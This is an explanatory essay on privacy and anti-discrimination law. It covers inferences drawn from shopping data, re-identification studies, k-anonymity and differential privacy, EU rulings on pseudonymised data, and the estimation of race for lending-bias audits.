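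Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including through machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. The score is protected, but purchases of ordinary toiletries are not unless the retailer uses them to link a customer to a health condition. Other states protect less. Virginia's list of sensitive data includes a health "diagnosis", and a retailer's prediction is arguably not one.

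| Rules | Grocery orders alone | The label "diabetes, 70 per cent" | What the supermarket must do about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Court of Justice | Unclear | Covered | Find an Article 9 exception |
| UK regulator | Usually not covered | Covered | Find an Article 9 exception under UK law |
| California | Ordinary personal information | Covered | Disclose it and limit its use on request |
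| Colorado | Usually not covered | Covered | Get consent, with a narrow exception |
| Washington | Usually not covered | Covered | Get consent, unless it needs the label for a service the customer requested |

These state laws matter less for credit than for shopping, because they largely exempt data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover. They would apply if the supermarket used the label to choose which vouchers to send, but a bank that used a similar label in a credit decision would mostly be subject to federal law.

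### Why a false guess is hard to correct

Someone wrongly labelled as having the disease can be treated the same as someone who has it. If a life insurer buys the supermarket's list and charges everyone on it more, the 1,500 healthy customers will pay higher premiums too. A false label can also be dangerous by itself, for instance if software wrongly marks a man as gay and his family or government finds out. Anti-discrimination law covers some of these cases. In the United States, an employer may be liable for rejecting someone it wrongly regards as disabled, but she must first discover why it rejected her.

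The GDPR gives a customer the right to see her personal data, including opinions and assessments of her. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. But this right doesn't help her if no label is kept. The supermarket might calculate the label when she logs in, use it to choose which offers to show her, and never store it. A lender's model might give lower scores to people who buy test strips without ever creating a label.

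Courts have also limited the purpose of the right of access. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the legal analysis behind the decisions in their cases. The Court held that the analysis was not itself personal data, because the right of access exists to let people check their data, not review an official's reasoning. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since strengthened the right to an explanation, but only for automated decisions important enough to fall under Article 22.

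Correcting a guess is harder still. Suppose a healthy customer finds the label and demands that the supermarket correct it. The supermarket can answer that nothing is inaccurate, because she did buy those products and 70 per cent of customers with similar purchases do have diabetes. She may have to hand over real health data, such as a blood test, to get the guess removed. If the guess concerns the future, such as "likely to default next year", no document can disprove it. Even if the supermarket deletes the label, the model may produce it again the next day from the same purchases.

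### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law controls what companies collect but does little about what they conclude from it. Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain three things:

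- why these data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision it will be used in
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The supermarket would have to explain why it is acceptable to guess illnesses from grocery orders, why the guess should affect a life insurance premium, and how often such guesses are wrong. It could fail on either of the first two points even if its guesses were rarely wrong. The proposal's main advantage over a wider Article 9 is that the plumber would not have to explain anything, because he infers nothing from his customers' surnames.

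One objection is that "acceptable" has no agreed meaning. People disagree about whether a car insurer may use a credit score, for example, and the company would be the first to judge whether its own practice is acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt leave the details to lawmakers and regulators, who would still have much to decide.

Another objection is that the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and necessity, so a new right would repeat existing duties. Wachter and Mittelstadt could reply by citing *YS* and *Nowak*, in which the Court said that the right to correct data does not allow a candidate to correct wrong answers after an exam. The objection has become stronger since the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, though many inferences, such as those used to target an advert or a voucher, probably remain outside Article 22.

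Companies object to the cost and to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Meeting the demand for statistical reliability also means collecting health data that the supermarket never asked for. To find out how often the diabetes label is wrong, the supermarket or the data company must learn which customers have diabetes.

Reliability also describes a group of guesses as a whole. If a regulator accepted 70 per cent as good enough for sending out recipe leaflets, 1,500 people would still have a false label. They would have to rely on the right to challenge the label, which they can use only if the supermarket tells them it has made a guess.

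## How far does anonymisation protect people from decisions based on their data?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that anonymises its customers' records can drop most of its data protection duties. Good anonymisation can prevent someone from tracing a record back to the person it describes. But a company may still learn patterns from the records and use them against people, including people whose data was never included. Anonymisation does little to prevent this, because companies usually keep the data to find patterns.

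### How ordinary facts single people out

Suppose a postcode has 10,000 residents, all under 80. There are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and date of birth. If birthdays were spread evenly, about 84 per cent of residents would share their combination with no one else in the postcode. If a record gave only sex and year of birth, more than 60 people would share each combination.

A decision about a person can be based on a record that doesn't name them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board of EU data protection authorities released for comment in July, describe identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the draft's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

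The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 1997 that people can be identified from records that don't name them. A Massachusetts agency had released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their families without names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode. She later estimated from the 1990 census that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got just over 60 per cent.

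Daniel Barth-Jones has objected that the Cambridge voter list covered only a little over half of the city's residents. Another man who shared the governor's details might have lived there without being registered to vote, so the match was less certain than it looked. Companies often defend their data by arguing that nobody can be sure a record is unique in the country, even if it is unique in the file.

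Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested that defence in 2019. They built a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct when the file covers only a small part of the population. They estimated that someone with 15 demographic facts could correctly re-identify 99.98 per cent of Americans in any dataset, however incomplete.

Records of behaviour are even more distinctive than demographic facts. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers, with codes in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings and their approximate dates were enough to single out 99 per cent of the subscribers, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They compared the file with public reviews by a few dozen users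 of the film website IMDb and found two almost certain matches.

De Montjoye and colleagues found similar results for movements and purchases. In 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, four places, each paired with a time and accurate to the hour and the nearest antenna, singled out 95 per cent of users. In three months of card records from 1.1 million people, four purchases, each known by shop and day, singled out 90 per cent. Making the places and times less precise reduced these shares only slowly. The figures measure how many people have a unique record. Anyone who wants to find a particular person must still learn four such details from another source, though a colleague, a former partner or a shop may easily know them.

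US health privacy rules let hospitals treat records as de-identified once they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most of the postcode. Removing these would have stopped Sweeney from identifying the governor. Removing a similar list would not anonymise the 50,000 old loan records held by the online lender in the earlier examples, because they include each borrower's shopping history and bank transactions, which are almost never the same for two people.

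### Re-identification with language models

Matching records used to take skill and patience, especially when the clues were in ordinary text, but language models have made it much easier. The 2023 experiment with Reddit comments showed that the models could guess traits such as age and place of birth, and more recent work has used them to identify people.

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could match accounts written by the same person under different names. At best, their method found 68 per cent of the true matches, with nine in ten of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. To check the results, the researchers needed people whose identities they already knew, so one test used people who had linked their accounts themselves. Such people may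 be easier to find than those who try to stay hidden.

Removing obvious identifiers from text offers limited protection. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Rui Xin, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical case descriptions. Tianshi Li (2026) examined interviews about AI that Anthropic had published without the interviewees' names. Li used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

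These findings matter legally because anonymity in EU law depends on the time, cost and labour needed to identify someone. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce all three further, including the effort of gathering clues from scattered public sources. If the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, anonymous data become personal again and the GDPR applies to whoever holds them. A company that rechecks its files every year still cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

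### Five matching records

Sweeney's own remedy, which she developed with Pierangela Samarati, was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on all the facts that an outsider might know. To achieve this, the publisher makes the facts coarser, for example by replacing a date of birth with a decade, and deletes records that still stand out. Suppose a hospital publishes a table with k = 5, and one group of matching records looks like this:

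| Sex | Decade of birth | Postcode area | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1970s | North | Depression |
| Female | 1970s | North | Depression |
| Female | 1970s | North | Depression |
| Female | 1970s | North | Depression |
| Female | 1970s | North | Depression |

An employer knows that one of its workers was born in 1974, lives in the north of the city and was a patient at this hospital. Five records match, and the employer can't tell which is hers, but all five contain the same diagnosis, so it learns what she has. If only four of the five did, it could still be 80 per cent sure. The EDPB warns about tables in which one value occurs in an overwhelming share of the matching records.

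In 2006, Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which also requires each group to contain several different diagnoses. But a group with five different kinds of cancer would satisfy a simple version of that rule and still reveal to the employer that she has cancer. Combining tables can also reveal a diagnosis, even if each table is safe by itself. If she visited two hospitals, and HIV is the only diagnosis that her groups in the two tables share, the employer can work out that she has it.

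The method also works badly for the data that lenders and retailers value most. A hospital can blur three columns and keep a useful table, but a supermarket that wanted each customer's yearly purchases to match those of four others would have to blur the records until they contained almost no useful information.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Publishing only totals can still reveal an individual's data. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its engineers earn a total of 550,000 euros a year. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that five of them, who form one team, earn 480,000 euros together. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns 70,000 euros.

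In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition of privacy that deals with such combinations. It applies to the procedure that produces the results, rather than to a particular table. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one person's record added or removed. M is a procedure that calculates something from the data and includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

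Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε is stricter. If ε is 0, each result has the same probability with or without any one person's record, so the results reveal nothing about the data. If ε is 1, including a person's record can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.72.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients in a district have diabetes. The true number is 38 with one particular woman included and 37 without her. The hospital adds random noise so that the chance of publishing a figure falls by a factor of 2.72 for each step away from the true number. A figure of 40 is two steps from 38 and three steps from 37, so it is 2.72 times as likely if she is included, while a figure of 35 is 2.72 times as likely if she is not. The published figure will be within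 3 of the true number about 97 per cent of the time.

The guarantee also limits what an insurer can learn from the figure. If the insurer initially put the chance that the hospital had counted her at 50 per cent, the result can move its estimate no higher than 73 per cent and no lower than 27 per cent. If it started at 10 per cent, its estimate can rise to at most 23 per cent. These limits hold whatever else the insurer knows and whatever software it uses, which no method based on removing columns can ensure.

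The protection weakens with every release. Two results with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2, which could move the insurer's estimate from 50 to 88 per cent. After ten such results, the bound on the ratio is about 22,000, which rules out very little. Organisations also choose ε themselves. The US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data. The formal guarantee at that value is extremely weak, although real attempts at re-identification may be much less successful than the bound allows. If a company advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε, people can therefore tell little about how well it protects their data.

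### The smoker's premium

Dwork's definition of differential privacy is meant to ensure that taking part in a study will make little difference to a person, but not that the study's findings will be harmless. She gives the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer. If an insurer knows that a participant smokes, it may raise his premium because of the finding. The study has then harmed him, but it would have harmed him just as much if he had not taken part, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion from everyone else's records. Dwork and Aaron Roth conclude in their 2014 textbook that the study did not breach his privacy.

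The EDPB makes a similar distinction. To test whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data, a company can produce the anonymised data twice, once with his record and once without. If the conclusion works equally well both times, it comes from information about the population as a whole. In another example, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and uses this to judge a new applicant who was never in the records. The judgement is personal data about her, but it does not turn the loan records into personal data.

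If a few thousand volunteers reveal both their purchases and their illnesses, a supermarket can learn which purchases indicate diabetes and apply the pattern to customers who would never have volunteered. Refusing to take part does not protect those customers. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this a "tyranny of the minority". The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that such predictions violate a separate kind of privacy, which he calls predictive privacy.

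Dwork's position seems right about the study but incomplete about the insurer. If a general finding breached the privacy of everyone it applied to, almost all medical research would do so, including research that persuades smokers to quit. But to raise a customer's premium, the insurer needs to know both the finding and that he smokes. His smoking is information about him, whether he disclosed it or the insurer guessed it from his shopping. A law can limit how the insurer gets and uses that information without restricting the study.

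### A lender with perfectly anonymous records

The lender in the postcode example needs very little data to build its model. It could delete all its old loan records and keep only this table:

| Postcode | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 120 |

The table does not describe any particular person, but it is enough to reproduce the whole blind model, which predicts an 18 per cent risk of default for applicants in postcode 1 and 12 per cent for those in postcode 2. Postcode predicts default only because more members of group A live in postcode 1, although the table does not record group membership.

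Differential privacy would hardly change this. If the numbers of borrowers are already public and the lender adds noise to the defaults with ε = 1, the typical error is about one default, so the scores might become 18.1 and 11.9. A member of group B in postcode 1, whose real risk is 10 per cent, would still get a score of about 18. Noise large enough to hide the difference of 60 defaults would also hide most of the useful patterns. The method protects individuals while preserving what is true of large groups, which usually includes the link between a proxy and ethnic origin or sex.

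To use the table, the lender must ask each new applicant for her postcode. A fuller model would also need her payment history, income and debts. Anonymisation has protected the 2,000 past borrowers, but the new applicant still has to identify herself and hand over her data.

### Noise and small groups

Privacy methods can also make decisions less accurate, and more so for some groups than others. Suppose a small immigrant community has 10 borrowers, of whom 1 defaulted, and the majority has 1,000, of whom 100 defaulted. If a privacy method changes each group's count by one default, the estimated default rate for the majority moves from 10 per cent to 9.9 or 10.1, but the estimate for the small community moves from 10 per cent to 0 or 20. k-anonymity may be worse, because a publisher that has to delete records with too few matches will delete members of small groups first.

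Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found in 2019 that training a model with differential privacy can reduce its accuracy more for some groups than for others. The usual method caps how much each record can change the model, then adds noise. Records unlike the rest would normally change the model most, so the cap removes more of what the model could learn from them. In one test, software that recognised people's sex from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and training it with differential privacy widened the gap. In 2020, David Pujol and colleagues simulated decisions, such as how to divide school funding, using population counts with noise added for privacy. They found that strict privacy settings could harm some groups much more than others.

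The harm is not inevitable. Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier comparisons had used models designed for ordinary training. When they chose the best design for private training, differences between groups more often shrank or hardly changed. A lender that adds noise therefore has to measure the effect on its own data, which will be scarcest for small groups.

### Data that are personal for one company and not for another

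Courts applying EU law have to decide how to treat records that one organisation can trace to people and another cannot. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.

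*The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* (Chiara, 2025) reports that Deloitte received 1,104 comments, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, agreed and argued that coded data remain personal for everyone as long as somebody has the key. The SRB answered that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte.

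In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal "in all cases and for every person", because codes may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data, and at that point the comments were personal data for the SRB. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote the comments. The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, so its purpose and effects need no further analysis. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but their definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's.

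Chiara derives four conditions from the judgment. Coded data are not personal for a recipient if the sender's safeguards prevent anyone from attributing the data to people, and the recipient cannot undo those safeguards, cannot identify people by other means, and does not pass the data to somebody who can. The last condition is hard to manage because a recipient may not know whether the next company can identify people.

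Suppose the online lender sends its 50,000 loan records to an analyst, with customer numbers in place of names. If the analyst works on the lender's behalf, the EDPB would treat the records as personal data for both of them, since a company could otherwise escape its duties by outsourcing. If the records went to an independent research institute, their status for the institute would depend on whether it could itself identify the borrowers. If it could not, it could train a model on the records without needing a legal basis under the GDPR, although they would still be personal data for the lender.

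Under the draft guidelines, a contract that forbids re-identification can support technical safeguards but does not count as a legal prohibition. A ban in law normally does count, unless there is evidence that the people it binds are likely to ignore it. A company also should not rely on the recipient's lack of interest in identifying people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

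### Can a model be anonymous?

A model built from personal data may still contain some of it. The simplest scoring formulas hold one weight for each of a few inputs, learned from thousands of borrowers, and probably reveal nothing about any of them. But a decision tree that keeps dividing the borrowers until each branch holds only one can in effect store a person's record, such as "aged 71, earns 90,000 euros, small postcode: defaulted". Language models can store text too. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of which included names and phone numbers.

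The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should assess each case. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model itself, or obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally. Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. A developer can support its claim of anonymity with documents showing, for instance, how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resists known attacks.

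The EDPB also considered a developer that collects its training data unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous. If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach should not make it unlawful. When a company feeds new people's data into the model, the GDPR applies to those data, but the earlier breach should not affect whether that processing is lawful. So a lender could in principle keep scoring applicants with an anonymous model it built from unlawfully collected records, as long as it handles each applicant's own data lawfully.

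Regulators can still take action over the original breach, but the developer may keep what it gained. US regulators have sometimes been stricter. After accusing the photo app Everalbum of misleading its users, the FTC required it in 2021 to delete face recognition models it had developed with their photographs.

### A narrower definition of personal data?

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed writing its own version of the *SRB* ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the wording quoted by the IAPP, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, and would not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could. The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

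The Commission's text on later recipients appears to go further than the Court did. Suppose the research institute sells the coded loan records to a data broker that holds enough other information to name the borrowers. On the EDPB's reading of the case law, the records in that sale are personal data for the broker and indirectly for the institute. Under the Commission's text, the institute could argue that the broker's ability to identify the borrowers does not make the records personal data for the institute.

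The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition should state what personal data are, not what they are not, and that the Commission should not decide how far data protection law reaches. A policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi said the change would have made it easier for companies in long chains of data sharing to claim that data were not personal from their perspective. Supporters of the change can reply that it makes little sense to impose all the GDPR's duties on a company that cannot find out whose data it holds. That argument is reasonable if the company keeps the data to itself, but not if it sells them on.

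A Council draft from February 2026 removed the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, says that a majority of member states' delegations wanted it removed. A proposed new Article 29a would instead put the factors for deciding whether someone is identifiable into the GDPR's binding text. The EDPB, rather than the Commission, would give an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. According to the Council, the presidency added a paragraph in June on what happens when an organisation passes on pseudonymised data.

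White reports that the Council's October position, which is not yet law, keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier Council text for leaving the holder-by-holder test only in the preamble, which is not binding. This may matter little in practice, because the Court's judgment interprets the definition that the Council wants to keep. But companies would lack a clear sentence to cite and would depend more on guidance from regulators.

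### Which duties end

An organisation no longer needs a legal basis to use data once they are anonymous for it. It may keep them indefinitely and use them for new purposes, and it does not have to answer requests to see, correct or delete them. Article 9's limits on special category data also stop applying.

Anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so the lender needs a legal basis for it, and an Article 9 exception if the records include information such as notes about illness. Under the EDPB's draft, the lender must tell customers what it is doing, avoid words such as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, and document its tests. If it keeps the original records, all its duties still apply to them. If a few borrowers remain identifiable, the whole file counts as personal data unless the lender separates their records from the rest.

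| Step | GDPR | Anti-discrimination law |
|---|---|---|
| The lender anonymises its old loan records | Applies | Nobody has yet been treated worse |
| It trains a model on the anonymous table | Does not apply | Nobody has yet been treated worse |
| It asks a new applicant for her details | Applies | US credit rules forbid some questions |
| It scores her and refuses the loan | Applies | Applies |

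Anti-discrimination law applies to decision rules built from anonymous data because it regulates how people are treated, whatever the source of the rule. A US employer whose hiring test excludes far more women than men cannot defend itself under Title VII by showing that it developed the test from anonymous records. European rules on direct and indirect discrimination do not allow this defence either.

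A company can discriminate without holding any data about the individuals it harms. The electricity company in the *CHEZ* case placed its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, and it needed no record of any resident's ethnic origin to do so. A lender that used its anonymous table to refuse every loan in postcode 1 would be in much the same position.

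## Must a decision-maker hold sensitive data to check for discrimination?

A lender that does not know its applicants' ethnic origin cannot count how many people of each origin it refuses, even though its model may treat the groups very differently by relying on proxies. Yet data protection law and some US credit rules restrict the collection of data on ethnic origin. To measure a disparity, someone has to record or estimate group membership. An organisation other than the decision-maker can do this, and a sample of applicants may be enough.

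### Mortgages and other loans in the United States

A US mortgage lender must ask home buyers for their race, ethnicity and sex, and larger lenders report the answers to the government with details of each application. Applicants may decline to answer, but if they do so in person, the lender must fill in the answers from their appearance or surname, so some of the official data are guesses. Lenders outside the reporting system can choose between Regulation B's broad racial categories and the finer ones that reporting lenders use, according to Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*.

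Outsiders can use these records to find disparities that no single applicant could notice. In a study of Boston mortgages from 1990, Alicia Munnell and colleagues found that lenders had refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10 per cent of white applicants. They then gathered further facts about the applicants, such as debts and credit histories. Among applicants who were similar in those respects, the gap was about 8 percentage points instead of 18.

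Collecting the data may cost lenders little. NCRC, a US coalition that campaigns for fair lending, points out that the standard mortgage application already asks for most of the information lenders report. In February 2026 the CFPB sought to extend the collection.

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, lenders generally may not ask about race except in a self-test, so regulators have had to estimate it. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Ally, a large car lender, had let dealers charge Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers between 0.20 and 0.29 percentage points more interest than white borrowers. Ally settled the case for 98 million dollars. Nobody had recorded any borrower's race, so the government had to estimate the size of the overcharge and who should get the money.

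### Small-business loans after the 2026 rule

In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect data on small businesses' credit applications, including whether the businesses are owned by women or minorities. More than sixteen years later, no lender yet has to comply with the federal requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule in 2023 but replaced it before lenders had to comply. The new rule, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026, and lenders must comply from 1 January 2028.

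| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 loans a year | At least 1,000 loans a year |
| Largest business covered | 5 million dollars in revenue | 1 million dollars in revenue |
| Price of the loan, reasons for refusal | Collected | Not collected |
| Racial categories | Detailed | Broad |
| Few applicants answer | Suggests that the lender discouraged them | Not automatically evidence of that |

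The new rule also leaves out farm loans, merchant cash advances and loans of $1,000 or less (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*). The number of workers is among the other facts that lenders no longer have to collect (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*).

Both versions include a firewall that keeps the people who decide on loans from seeing the demographic answers. The first reports are due by 1 June 2029, according to National Law Review. The CFPB will decide how much to publish only after at least a year of data collection. This leaves lenders unsure whether claimants and campaigners will be able to use the data, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

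The CFPB expects the changes to simplify the rule and improve the data. NCRC objects that the data is meant to show whether similar businesses whose owners differ only in race or sex get equal access to credit. It also argues that collection was already cheap, so cutting it saves little. The loss of pricing data seems the most serious change. If a lender charges one bakery 8 per cent interest and a similar one 12 per cent, the two approvals will look the same in the new data. The data will still show which groups lenders refuse more often, but not which groups pay more for credit.

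### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors who have no record of people's race often estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 for research on health care. The method combines US census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname with census figures on where members of each racial group live.

Suppose 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. Suppose also that 1 in every 10,000 members of A lives in her neighbourhood, compared with 4 in every 10,000 members of B. Of a million people with her surname, 600,000 belong to A, and about 60 of them should live in that neighbourhood. The other 400,000 belong to B, and about 160 of them should live there. The probability that she belongs to A is therefore 60 out of 220, or 27 per cent.

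This is an application of Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(area | A) + P(B | surname) × P(area | B)]

Only the ratio of the two location figures matters, so the calculation reduces to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 4) = 0.6 / 2.2, or about 0.27.

The formula assumes that within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails if, for instance, immigrants from one region share a few surnames and settle in the same district. Some surnames also reveal little about race. In the 2010 census, about 71 per cent of Americans named Smith were white and 23 per cent were Black, so an estimate for a Smith depends heavily on the address. The method works better where neighbourhoods are segregated, and worse for a Black family in a mostly white suburb.

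### How estimates distort the measured gap

An auditor can get the disparity wrong even if the probabilities of group membership are right on average. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two postcodes. Group A makes up 80 per cent of applicants in postcode 1 and 20 per cent in postcode 2, and the rest belong to group B. In postcode 1 the lender approves 60 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B, and in postcode 2 it approves 80 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B. The auditor knows each postcode's make-up and overall approval rate, but not any applicant's group.

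| Method | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual group membership | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| Assign everyone to the likelier group | 62% | 88% | 26 points |
| Count everyone partly in each group | 67.2% | 82.8% | 15.6 points |

The method in the second row counts everyone in postcode 1 as A and everyone in postcode 2 as B, so it treats the whole difference between postcodes as a difference between groups. The method in the third row counts each resident of postcode 1 as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. It handles the difference between postcodes correctly, but it assigns neighbours the same approval rate whatever their group, so it misses most of the 10-point gap between neighbours in different groups.

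Jiahao Chen and colleagues explained these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019) and tested both methods on US mortgage applications, where they could compare the estimates with recorded race. When they used location to estimate race, assigning people to groups generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended strongly on the probability required for assignment. Counting people partly in each group tended to understate it. An auditor can therefore make a lender look better or worse by choosing the method, and a regulator should not accept a single figure without knowing how the auditor produced it.

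Newer methods give a range or use more information. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues studied tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service, which does not ask taxpayers for their race. They combined the partial-count estimate with a second estimate that overstates the disparity under certain conditions, mainly that differences within neighbourhoods run in the same direction as differences between them. In the example above, the range would run from 15.6 to 43.3 points. It is wide because a postcode alone is a weak predictor of group membership. Using first names, surnames and detailed locations, the researchers found that the agency had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. In 2023 the head of the agency told Congress that its own initial findings supported this conclusion and promised to change how it selected returns for audit.

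Cory McCartan and colleagues proposed a correction that relies on surnames. It assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and have similar circumstances. This allows the method to separate the effect of race from that of the neighbourhood. In a test on North Carolina voter records, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 per cent. The assumption seems reasonable for party registration but less safe for job applications, because an employer may react to the surname itself.

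### The CFPB's answer to lenders

When the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test from its credit rules, several lenders and trade groups asked it to confirm that they could still estimate the racial make-up of their applicants. One pointed out that other federal and state disparate-impact laws would still require lenders to examine the effects of their policies. Another wanted to use the results to plan lending in underserved areas.

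The CFPB declined to answer. It said that guidance on complying with the credit act would probably be "too nuanced and detailed to be appropriate for inclusion in a regulation", and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other laws.

The CFPB's 2026 rule therefore neither forbids the estimates nor protects lenders that make them. Other passages may discourage a cautious lender from making them. The CFPB says the threat of disparate impact claims compels lenders to analyse their lending by protected group, and warns that these analyses may lead to racial balancing. It also treats asking about marital status, age or income, outside the purposes the act permits, as direct evidence that a lender may have considered a prohibited ground. That passage is about asking applicants rather than estimating, but a lender's lawyers may not want to rely on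 the difference.

Under Regulation B, lenders can keep the results of a self-test for discrimination confidential if they correct any likely violations and the test produces information that they could not get from their loan files. A survey of applicants can qualify, but an estimate based on the names and addresses in those files probably does not. A lender that finds a disparity through such an estimate may therefore have created evidence that a state attorney general could use against it.

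### The AI Act's permission to check for bias

An estimated ethnic origin is itself special category data, so European companies cannot avoid the restrictions on sensitive data by estimating ethnic origin instead of collecting it. Many EU countries also have no census of ethnic origin from which to calculate the estimates. A developer needs to know the protected attribute for some people even if it only wants to measure how strongly its inputs act as proxies, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

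The original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop or market them, process special category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. A lender that buys its scoring model from a software company can now use such data to check the model for bias itself.

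The processing must be "strictly necessary", and the company has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
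- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The permission does not oblige anyone to check these systems for bias.

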